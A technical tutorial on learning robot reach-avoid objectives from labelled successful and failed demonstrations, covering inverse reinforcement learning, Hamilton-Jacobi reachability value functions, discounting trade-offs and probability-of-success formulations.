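# Learning reach-avoid objectives from successful and failed demonstrations

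## The task, the data and the basic concepts

Under a reach-avoid objective, an agent must reach a goal without first entering any state that counts as a failure, such as a collision. If engineers can describe the goal, the dangers and the agent's motion exactly, they can use control theory to compute what the agent should do. Often they can't. For example, nobody has a formula for passing a stranger in a corridor at a comfortable distance. But people can still attempt the task, and they can usually tell afterwards whether an attempt went well. The objective can therefore be learned from recorded attempts, each marked as a success or a failure.

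*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) took this approach with a telepresence robot, which a remote user drives around to meet people. The robot had to reach a person it was going to interact with while avoiding another person who stood or walked nearby. An expert drove 47 such runs in an area of 5 by 5 metres while a motion-capture system recorded everyone's position. Because driving a real robot into people was unacceptable, the team recorded 59 failed runs in a simulator, where they deliberately drove the robot into people, followed them around or parked beside them.

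A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory used for learning, whoever or whatever produced it. The success or failure label applies to the whole trajectory and doesn't identify which moment decided the outcome.

### States, policies and the reach-avoid set

The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything relevant from the past. For the telepresence robot, each state consisted of the positions of the robot and the bystander and the direction the bystander faced, all rounded to a grid, which gave 837,808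 states. The robot had nine actions, as it could move in eight directions or stop.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards,

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the value function of a policy gives the expected return from each starting state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for a robot that acts five times a second, so a reward 20 seconds away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

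A reach-avoid task adds two sets of states. The target set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the states that count as reaching the goal, and the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which an unacceptable event, such as a collision, has already happened. A trajectory succeeds if there is some step $T$ with $s_T \in \mathcal{T}$ and $s_t \notin \mathcal{F}$ for every $t \le T$. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses this definition and also assumes that a trajectory can never leave an unsafe state, so any collision ends the attempt. Some simulators let the robot continue after hitting a person, so a run can reach the goal and still be a failure.

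From some states no policy will do. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define the reach-avoid set as the states from which success is possible:

$$\mathcal{RA}(\mathcal{T};\mathcal{F}) = \{\, s \mid \exists\, \mathbf{u},\ \tau \ge 0:\ \xi_s^{\mathbf{u}}(\tau) \in \mathcal{T}\ \text{ and }\ \xi_s^{\mathbf{u}}(\kappa) \notin \mathcal{F}\ \text{ for all } \kappa \in [0,\tau] \,\}$$

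Here $\xi_s^{\mathbf{u}}(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ after starting from $s$ and applying the controls $\mathbf{u}$. Hsu and colleagues point out that we get the wrong set if we separately compute the states from which the robot can reach the target and those from which it can stay safe forever, then take the overlap. Suppose a person blocks the only doorway. The robot can wait indefinitely or reach the goal by pushing through, but it can't do both, so the overlap wrongly includes its state. Or suppose a robot is rolling too fast to stop before a wall, which puts it in the backward reachable tube (the states from which entering the failure set can no longer be prevented). If the goal line comes before the wall, the robot still succeeds, but the overlap wrongly excludes its state.

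These definitions assume that the controls determine the outcome. When chance also affects it, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the question of whether a trajectory succeeds with the probability that a policy's trajectory succeeds, and the reach-avoid set with the set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability at least $p$.

### Why neither half is enough

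A robot can stay safe by not moving, and it can reach its goal more easily if it is allowed to hit things, as Hsu and colleagues note in passing. Both problems occur in crowd navigation. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 3 by 3 metre arena with up to 21 pedestrians. At such densities, geometric collision-avoidance methods often find no velocity that is free of risk, so the robot stops, which is known as the "freezing robot problem". Their learned policy rarely froze and reached the goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density, but in the densest crowd only 86.4% of episodes were free of collisions. A score based only on arrivals would therefore have counted more than one in nine of those episodes as successes despite a collision.

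Raising the penalty for collisions is the obvious fix, but Zhang and colleagues warn that large penalties can themselves encourage freezing. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids having to price a collision in units of progress. It keeps a separate cost $c$, positive in the failure set, and solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le d.$$

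The limit $d$ applies to an average, so it can permit some collisions. For example, if $c$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a collision ends the run, and there is no discounting, then $d = 0.05$ permits a collision in one run out of twenty. This is weaker than a hard constraint, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes as one that the system may never violate. The constraint also doesn't make the robot arrive, so the reward has to encourage that. Most importantly for a task like the telepresence robot's, someone has to supply both $r$ and $c$.

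### What successful demonstrations leave out

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), distinguishes this from behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A learned reward can remain useful when the situation differs from the one in the demonstrations. If the furniture moves, the copied actions may be useless, but the robot can still use a reward for arriving without touching anyone to make a new plan.

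Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Some methods handle this by preferring the most random policy that still matches the demonstrations (maximum-entropy inference). In the extreme case, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding result that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to such a state-dependent term.

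That ambiguity is fairly harmless, at least while the environment stays the same, because all of these rewards lead to the same behaviour. Ambiguity is dangerous when the rewards agree wherever the expert went but disagree elsewhere. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a small example. An agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid, which contains some unsafe cells, from one corner to the opposite one. At each step it has a 20% chance of moving at random, so even the expert's policy, which is optimal for the true reward, has a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

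Zhou and Li gave the learner 10,000 expert trajectories, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The algorithm searched for a reward under which the agent's average feature totals would match the expert's, where the features measured closeness to four landmark cells. It identified the goal but gave the unsafe cells nearly the same reward as their neighbours, and the resulting policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%.

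An expert who slips about one time in four would never produce 10,000 clean runs by luck, so these demonstrations must have been selected from the expert's runs, which removed the evidence the learner needed. The grid is tiny and its features are crude, so the 82.6% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for any real robot. But this kind of filtering is common. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds most robot-learning datasets strongly biased towards successful expert runs, with failed ones frequently discarded or only coarsely labelled. When Zhou and Li instead gave the learner examples of unsafe trajectories, found by a program that checks policies against a stated limit of 20%, the probability of entering an unsafe cell fell to 19.0%.

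Successful runs carry some evidence about danger. A driver who only wanted to arrive would go straight, so a detour around a bystander suggests that something there is worth avoiding. But the detour doesn't show how bad going straight would be. The driver might take the same curved path whether that would kill the person or mildly annoy them, and *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) argues that it will often be impossible to tell catastrophic events from merely undesirable ones on this kind of evidence. Sometimes a reward learned from successes misses the danger entirely. In a simulated version of the navigation task, Shiarlis and colleagues found that the reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, while adding failed runs produced the expected dip.

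### Three ways to fail

A failure label can cover quite different events. The simplest is entering the failure set, for example when the robot hits someone. In this case, the final state of the trajectory is itself unacceptable.

An agent can also get stuck. In a trap state, it can no longer complete the task whatever it does. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has pushed an object off the table. In other cases, the agent has only stopped moving. The navigation benchmark in *FLUX* (2026) ends an episode as "stuck" when the robot moves less than 0.1 metres in more than two seconds, a rule that would also apply to a robot sensibly waiting for people to pass.

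Finally, the agent can run out of time. The label then depends partly on the time limit, so a slow but careful run could succeed under one limit and fail under another. *FLUX* allows 120 seconds. *TASC* (2026) allows 20 seconds and treats a timeout as a proxy for freezing, while *HiCrowd* (2026) allows three times the straight-line travel time and measures freezing separately, as the share of time steps at zero velocity.

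*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from truncation, which depends only on elapsed time. The distinction affects what a learner should conclude from an episode's ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the deadline only keeps training episodes short, it isn't part of the environment, and the last state before the cut-off may have been a good one. Li and colleagues assume that every failed trajectory ends in a trap state, which is right for the object on the floor but wrong for a robot that ran out of time two metres from its goal.

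Combining collisions and timeouts into a single failure rate can hide large differences in how a policy fails. Wang and colleagues trained a policy by copying successful runs only and tested it in three simulated rooms. In one room it collided in 3.3% of runs and timed out in 12.0%. In another it collided in 30.7% and timed out in 0.7%. The combined failure rate was about twice as high in the second of these rooms, but the collision rate was about nine times as high.

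### Where failed demonstrations come from

The 59 failed telepresence runs were deliberate. Deliberate failures are easy to produce, require no expert, and hurt nobody in a simulator. The collectors can also choose which failures to cover, but the data then contains only failures someone thought of. A person trying to hit a pedestrian also behaves oddly from the first step, unlike a person who hits one by mistake.

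Accidental failures occur whenever people collect data by hand. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, call them unavoidable and train on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube with a remotely operated arm. Some users may produce mostly failures. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, consider novices steering a powered wheelchair that is hard to control, though their preliminary results come from a simulated point moving past one obstacle. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, ask what a robot can learn when humans provide no successful example, and their experiments suggest that the failures still contain usable information. Someone who fails by accident was trying to succeed, so much of the trajectory may be good. Prabhakar and Billard describe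 runs that start well and end in a collision, where every point gets the same bad label, including those in the good early part.

Failed demonstrations can also come from learned agents. The method of Li and colleagues starts with only successful demonstrations and collects failed ones as the agent trains. Wang and colleagues took both kinds from a policy that another method had already trained, using nine successful samples for every collision sample. Such data covers the situations where a learned policy actually fails, but it also reflects the behavior of that one policy. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) compares runs by human operators, who could arrange several kinds of anomaly for each task, with runs by a learned policy. The policy's runs contained fewer kinds of failure but were closer to real use. A policy's failures can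 also be subtle. In *WorldGuide* (2026), the failed runs of under-trained robot policies often looked almost identical to successful ones until a missed grasp or an early release.

Some failed attempts provide no information about the task. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the logs of a 96-robot training run record system errors separately from failed trials. This seems wise, since a controller crash is not evidence that the robot was in a place it should avoid. The ratio of successes to failures in a dataset also needs careful interpretation. Miyamoto and colleagues' even split and the telepresence study's 47 successes and 59 failures reflect what the collectors set out to gather, so neither ratio measures how likely an attempt is to succeed.

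## Encoding the goal region and the unsafe states in one value function

The reach-avoid set contains the states from which a robot can still succeed, but its definition doesn't provide a way to compute it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, gives every state a number whose sign shows whether the state is in the set. Engineers traditionally compute these numbers on a grid covering all the states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Reinforcement learning can approximate the numbers from sampled transitions, which allows larger problems and doesn't require a formula for the robot's motion.

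### Margin functions

Two margin functions describe the task. The target margin $l$ is positive outside the target set, and the failure margin $g$ is positive inside the failure set:

$$l(s) \le 0 \iff s \in \mathcal{T}, \qquad g(s) > 0 \iff s \in \mathcal{F}.$$

Low values of both $l$ and $g$ are therefore good, and both functions are usually based on distances. Suppose a telepresence robot succeeds when it comes within 1.5 metres of the person it is meant to meet and fails if it comes within 0.4 metres of a bystander. Then $l$ can be the distance to the person minus 1.5, and $g$ 0.4 minus the distance to the bystander. A robot 3.5 metres from the person and 1.4 metres from the bystander has $l = 2$ and $g = -1$.

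If there are several obstacles, $g$ is the largest of their margins, since touching any one of them is a failure. If the target has several conditions, $l$ is the largest of their margins, since all of them must hold. Margins can depend on more than position. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies a drone race in which the overtaking drone reaches its target when it is ahead of its rival, flying faster and lined up with the gate. It must also stay out of the air disturbed by the rival's propellers, and the required separation grows with the height difference between the two drones.

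### One score for a whole trajectory

Hsu and colleagues combine the two margins into a single payoff for a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\min_{\tau \ge 0}\ \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau),\ \max_{0 \le \kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa) \Big\}.$$

For each possible stopping time $\tau$, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at that moment and the worst failure margin up to that moment. The result is at most zero only if the robot is in the target set at time $\tau$ and hasn't entered the failure set on the way. The outer minimum picks the best stopping time, so the payoff is at most zero exactly when the trajectory succeeds.

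A run that reaches the target after a collision still counts as a failure. Suppose the target margins along a run are 2, 1 and −1, and the failure margins are −1, 0.5 and −1. The robot ends in the target set, but it hit something at the second step. The scores for the three stopping times are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the payoff is 0.5 and the run is a failure.

The value function $V(s)$ is the lowest payoff that any sequence of actions can achieve from $s$, and $s$ belongs to the reach-avoid set exactly when $V(s) \le 0$. A value of −0.5 means that the best plan has half a unit to spare at its tightest point, which may be a narrow gap or a shallow arrival in the target set. A positive value is the amount by which the best plan falls short.

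The payoff also avoids both errors that come from intersecting the "can reach" and "can stay safe" sets. At the blocked doorway, waiting might give a best target margin of 1 and a worst failure margin of −1, while pushing through might give −1 and 1. Optimizing each margin separately would combine the two values of −1, which no single plan achieves together. The joint payoff is 1 under either plan. In general, the lowest achievable maximum of two quantities is at least the maximum of their separate lowest values, and it is often higher.

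If the robot crosses the goal line and then hits a wall, nothing after the crossing, including the collision, affects the payoff. Hsu and colleagues want this behaviour for preconditions, such as the rule that a car must not enter a junction until it has reached a position where conflicting traffic can see it.

### From the payoff to a recursive equation

Searching over every possible trajectory is impractical, but the payoff has a structure that lets us work one step at a time. There are two options at state $s$. Stopping immediately scores $\max\{l(s), g(s)\}$. Continuing to the next state $s'$ scores the larger of $g(s)$ and whatever the robot can achieve from $s'$, because the current failure margin stays on the record. Taking the better option gives

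$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ \max\{l(s), g(s)\},\ \max\big\{g(s), \min_a V(s')\big\} \Big\}.$$

Since $g(s)$ appears in both terms, it can move outside:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \min_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}.$$

This is the reach-avoid Bellman equation. It uses only minima and maxima, whereas the Bellman equation in ordinary reinforcement learning adds the current reward to the value of the next state.

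Consider a robot that passes a bystander on its way to the goal. It moves from state A to state B to a state T in the target set. The margins $(l, g)$ are $(2, -1)$ at A, $(1, -0.5)$ at B, where the robot is closest to the bystander, and $(-1, -1)$ at T. Working backwards:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(T) &= -1,\\
V(B) &= \max\{-0.5,\ \min\{1, -1\}\} = -0.5,\\
V(A) &= \max\{-1,\ \min\{2, -0.5\}\} = -0.5.
\end{aligned}$$

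The robot can win from A, and the tight squeeze at B determines its value.

### Why the equation needs a discount

The true value function satisfies this equation, but sometimes other functions do too. For example, suppose a robot with a dead battery is parked outside the target set, with $l = 1$ and $g = -1$. Its next state is always its current one, so the equation becomes $V = \max\{-1, \min\{1, V\}\}$, and every number from −1 to 1 is a solution. The true value is 1, since the robot will never reach the target, but a learning algorithm that started with a guess of −0.5 would never change it and would keep classifying the state as winnable.

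Value iteration, which starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, avoids this problem when the update is a contraction. An update $B$ is a contraction if there is some number $\kappa < 1$ such that, for any two guesses,

$$\|B[V_1] - B[V_2]\|_\infty \le \kappa\, \|V_1 - V_2\|_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest difference at any state. Repeated updates then shrink every initial error, and there is only one solution. The minima and maxima in the reach-avoid equation never enlarge a difference, but they can pass it on at full size.

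Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out the same defect when the only question is whether a system enters a set. If no margin is below $-L$, any constant lower than $-L$ solves that equation at every state. Li, Lee and colleagues give a reach-avoid example with a single state variable that drifts away from zero. The controller can win from positions between −2 and 0.5. The true value jumps at 0.5, where the drift exactly balances the controller's advantage over the worst disturbance. Li, Lee and colleagues construct another solution of the same equation that gives a different winning region.

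Hsu and colleagues fix this by imagining that each episode continues with probability $\gamma$ and ends with probability $1-\gamma$. If it ends, only the current margins count. The discounted equation is

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{l(s), \min_a V_\gamma(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ now shrinks any difference between two guesses of the next state's value, so the update is a contraction with $\kappa = \gamma$. For the parked robot, the equation becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V$ for any guess between −1 and 1, and its only solution is $V = 1$.

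A learner can apply this equation without knowing the transition function. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and after observing a move from $s$ to $s'$ it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma\max\big\{g(s), \min\{l(s), \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\}\big\} - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The published rule has a maximum over $a'$ where the Bellman equation has a minimum. This must be a misprint, because low values are good here and a maximum would assume that the robot always chooses its worst next action.

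Hsu and colleagues prove that the learned values converge with probability 1 to the solution of the discounted equation. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions with deterministic transitions. The learner must keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose errors can make the learned values too high or too low.

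### What the discount costs

The discounted value is never lower than the true one, because stopping now gives a value of $\max\{l(s), g(s)\}$, and the option to continue can lower this value but never raise it. A smaller $\gamma$ puts more weight on stopping now, which raises the discounted value. Therefore, if $\gamma_1 \le \gamma_2$, every state accepted under $\gamma_1$ is also accepted under $\gamma_2$, and every state accepted under either is winnable. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the accepted set grows towards the full reach-avoid set, provided this set has an interior and the value function isn't flat along its zero boundary.

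An exact solution therefore errs only by rejecting winnable states. The chain from A to T shows how easily this happens:

| State | $l$ | $g$ | Undiscounted value | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.115 | 0.24 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.2 |
| T | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At $\gamma = 0.8$, for example, $V(B) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$, and $V(A) = 0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-0.2) = 0.24$. The robot is two safe steps from its goal, but its starting state is rejected because $V(A)$ is positive. $V(A)$ becomes negative only when the discount factor is above about 0.87.

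The classification also depends on the scale of the margins, which does not affect the sign of the undiscounted value. If we cap $l$ at 0.5, the target set stays the same, but $V(A)$ at $\gamma = 0.8$ falls from 0.24 to −0.14, so $A$ is accepted again. With this form of discounting, the units of $l$ and $g$ are therefore part of the method, particularly when the margins mix metres with metres per second.

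A discount factor very close to 1 avoids most false rejections but slows learning. Each full update is only guaranteed to shrink the error to $\gamma$ times its previous size, so a tenfold reduction can take about 22 updates at 0.9, about 230 at 0.99 and about 23,000 at 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that their neural network learned poorly if training began at 0.99. In several experiments they started at 0.8 and halved the gap to 1 after each twentieth of training, up to 0.999999. On a problem with a point moving past obstacles, the accepted region began close around the target and spread outward as the discount factor rose.

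### Discounting that keeps the exact set

Another option is to put the discount inside the payoff. Li, Lee and colleagues multiply the margins at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With this section's signs and no disturbance, their equation is

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \gamma \min_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}.$$

Multiplying a number by $\gamma^t$ never changes its sign, so a trajectory's discounted payoff is negative exactly when its undiscounted payoff is. The update is still a contraction. In the chain, $V(A)$ is −0.45 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and −0.4 at $\gamma = 0.8$, so A is accepted in both cases. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already put the discount inside a reach-avoid value function. The full versions in both papers also assume that an opponent chooses the worst disturbance at each step, which is one way to account for a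 bystander whose movements the robot can't predict.

Akametalu and colleagues had considered a discount of this kind in 2018 but rejected it because a positive margin shrinks as it moves further into the future, so failing later looks better than failing now. The parked robot's value does shrink, from its true value of 1 to 0 under the new equation. But the sign still separates success from failure as long as success requires a value strictly below zero. For the same reason, Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, assume that the target set and the set of allowed states are open, meaning that neither includes its boundary. They prove that in continuous time, with a discount of $e^{-\lambda t}$, the states with negative value are exactly the reach-avoid set for every positive $\lambda$.

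The discount can also make the value function easier to learn. Li, Lee and colleagues prove that their value function changes no faster with the state than the steeper of the two margins, provided that $\gamma$ times the dynamics' Lipschitz constant (the most by which one step can magnify the distance between two states) is less than 1. In their one-variable example, this requires $\gamma$ below about 0.990. The undiscounted value function in that example has a jump, which would be hard for a neural network to fit.

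These exactness results assume exact arithmetic. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that wins after 200 steps with one unit to spare has a value of about $-7 \times 10^{-10}$, while a state that never wins has a value of 0 or more, so a small numerical error can erase the difference. Li, Gong and Herbert show the problem with a point that moves along a line at up to one unit per second. The target lies between −1 and 1, and positions at or beyond ±2 are unsafe. Starting near ±2, the point needs about a second, or 50 solver steps, to reach the target. With $\lambda = 100$, the values changed so little between steps that the solver met its convergence criterion after 6 steps. The computed values of some winnable positions near ±2 were also slightly positive.

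Heavy discounting was attractive because it cut computing time, from about 76 seconds to 1.9 on a simple car model when $\lambda$ was raised from 1.5 to 10,000. Li, Gong and Herbert suggest keeping $\lambda$ between one and three times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The practical gain over the formulation of Hsu and colleagues is limited. A moderate discount no longer excludes distant states by construction, but rounding can still exclude them if the discount is extreme.

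El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, develop an exact contraction for tasks that involve only reaching or only avoiding. They write that earlier work achieved either contraction or the exact meaning, but the two reach-avoid formulations above have both. Their more distinctive contribution is a numerical scheme that checks the margin at fine intervals between updates, which matters if a robot can cross a thin region between two decisions. They prove that the scheme's answer converges to the continuous-time one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses the older approach, a discounted equation that recovers the original one only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

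### Choosing actions, staying at the goal and meeting deadlines

A negative value means that a winning plan exists, but picking the action with the lowest next value may not carry it out. Suppose the robot at A can also wait. In the undiscounted chain, A and B both have the value −0.5, so waiting looks as good as moving and the robot could wait forever. Either form of discounting breaks the tie by giving B a lower value than A. Li, Lee and colleagues show more generally that lowering $\gamma$ favours plans that arrive sooner. In continuous time, Li, Gong and Herbert warn that following the slope of their infinite-horizon value function still doesn't guarantee arrival. They compute a version that depends on the time remaining and use it to steer towards the earliest possible arrival.

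A reach-avoid objective also doesn't constrain what happens after the robot arrives. A robot that reaches the goal and then hits a wall has still met the objective, which is reasonable for a race but not for a robot that must stop and talk to someone. Li, Gong and Herbert therefore treat "stabilize-avoid" as a separate task, in which the robot must reach the target, remain safe forever and settle within a region inside the target.

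The solution has two steps. The first finds a region inside the target where a controller can hold the system despite disturbances, using a function that also guarantees steady convergence towards the middle of that region. The second solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with this smaller region as the target. The robot follows the reach-avoid controller until it enters the region, then switches to the holding controller. As a result, the state in which the robot is heading for the wall no longer counts as winnable.

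Deadlines need a further extension. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define a task with two ways to succeed. The system can reach a target by the deadline, or it can be in a specified terminal set when the deadline arrives, and in both cases it must stay within its constraints until then. For example, a delivery robot might have two minutes to reach a customer, but also succeed if it is in a waiting bay when the time runs out. With $m$ as the margin of the terminal set and $H$ as the deadline, the payoff in this section's signs is

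$$\min\Big\{ \min_{\tau \le H}\max\big\{l(s_\tau), \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa)\big\},\ \max\big\{m(s_H), \max_{\kappa \le H} g(s_\kappa)\big\} \Big\}.$$

The first part is the usual reach-avoid payoff, cut off at the deadline, and the second adds the fallback. Hirsch and colleagues show that one equation with different boundary conditions covers this task and five standard ones, including pure avoidance and being in a given place at a given time. The value now depends on the time remaining as well as the state, so a state that is winnable with a minute left may no longer be winnable with ten seconds left.

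### When only labels exist

Everything so far assumes that someone can write down $l$ and $g$. Otherwise, a learner has to construct these margins from labels. Several recent systems do this for the failure set. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), annotators label the robot's observations, and the system learns a margin whose sign separates failures from other states. It then computes safe behaviour inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot would observe next, so the robot doesn't have to collect more dangerous experience. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the same approach. The method is meant for failures that are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a bag whose contents have spilled onto a table.

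*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) fits the margin with a hinge loss, which penalises the classifier unless its score is on the correct side of zero by at least a chosen amount. It then multiplies the score by 0.1 and applies tanh, which keeps the sign but limits the result to between −1 and 1. This makes the value function easier to learn.

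However, a classifier's score doesn't measure distance to the failure set. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* finds that margins based on these scores jump abruptly at the edge of the failure set, and that this steepness can carry over into the value function. A robot one metre from the failure set may then have nearly the same margin as a robot ten metres away.

Under the discounting of Hsu and colleagues, margins like these turn the discount into a hidden time limit. Suppose $l$ is 1 everywhere outside the target and −1 inside it, and $g$ is −1 along a safe path. A state $n$ steps from the target then has the value

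$$V_\gamma = 1 - 2\gamma^n,$$

which is negative only while $\gamma^n$ exceeds one half. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this accepts states up to 6 steps away, and at 0.99 up to 68. For a robot that acts five times a second, 68 steps is less than 14 seconds, so a careful route around a crowd could count as unwinnable merely because it takes longer. A learner that builds its margins from yes-or-no labels should either use a discount factor very close to 1 or put the discount inside the payoff.

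A reach-avoid learner needs a target margin too, which it could fit in the same way from observations labelled as completed or not. But both classifiers require labels on individual states, and the labels on demonstrations apply to whole trajectories. For a recorded run that ends at step $H$, a success label provides only one inequality:

$$\min_{\tau \le H}\ \max\Big\{ l(s_\tau),\ \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa) \Big\} \le 0.$$

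A failure label means that the same quantity is positive. This is true whether the robot never reached the target or entered the failure set first, so the label alone doesn't show which margin to adjust or at which state. A learner could satisfy the inequality for every failed run by marking the run's first state unsafe, unless a successful run had passed through that state. To use the value function, the learner therefore needs either a rule for identifying which states in a trajectory caused the failure, or labels that distinguish collisions from runs that never reached the target.

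## Terminal rewards and the probability of safe success

A terminal reward can be computed from the outcome of a run alone, which is what a success or failure label provides. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the target set before the failure set, and with 0 if it enters the failure set first. The reward at every other step is 0. Higher values are therefore better in this section, unlike the margin-based values in the previous section.

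Without discounting, a successful run has a return of 1 and every other run has a return of 0. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big] = \mathbb{P}_\pi\big(\text{reach } \mathcal{T} \text{ before } \mathcal{F} \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

The policy with the highest expected return is the one most likely to succeed, provided the robot receives the reward only once. If it received 1 for every step it spent in the target set, it would get a higher return by staying longer, and its expected return would no longer be a probability.

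A robot is three cells from its goal. Moving fast advances it one cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it into a pit. Moving carefully advances it one cell with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A robot that always moves fast succeeds with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. One that always moves carefully can keep retrying, so it succeeds with probability 1 and takes six steps on average.

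### Computing the probability

The highest achievable probability $V(s)$ satisfies a simple recursion, provided that the target and failure sets don't overlap:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & s \in \mathcal{T},\\ 0 & s \in \mathcal{F},\\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proved a general version of this for problems such as steering an aircraft to its destination without a collision. If every policy eventually ends in either the target set or the failure set, then under some continuity conditions a fixed rule that depends only on the current state maximizes the probability of reaching the target safely.

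Like the undiscounted margin equation, this recursion can have more than one solution. For the parked robot it reduces to $V = V$, which every value satisfies, although the true probability is 0. The true probability is the smallest non-negative solution, as Chatterjee and colleagues prove for their setting, so value iteration should start from 0.

The same scheme works with deadlines. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) adds the remaining time to the state and freezes the system once it enters either set. The learner gets a reward of 1 at the deadline if the system is in the target set. Hoshino and Nakahira prove that the expected sum of rewards equals the probability of succeeding by the deadline. Earlier formulas for this probability multiplied safety indicators along the run, so standard reinforcement learning, which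 adds rewards, can't use them. The new sum contains at most one non-zero reward, so the learner can set $\gamma = 1$.

A deadline can make caution a bad choice. The careful robot succeeds with probability 0.656 when it has six steps, which is worse than 0.729, and with probability 0.773 when it has seven. A policy that accounts for the time left can do better than both by starting carefully and speeding up when time runs short.

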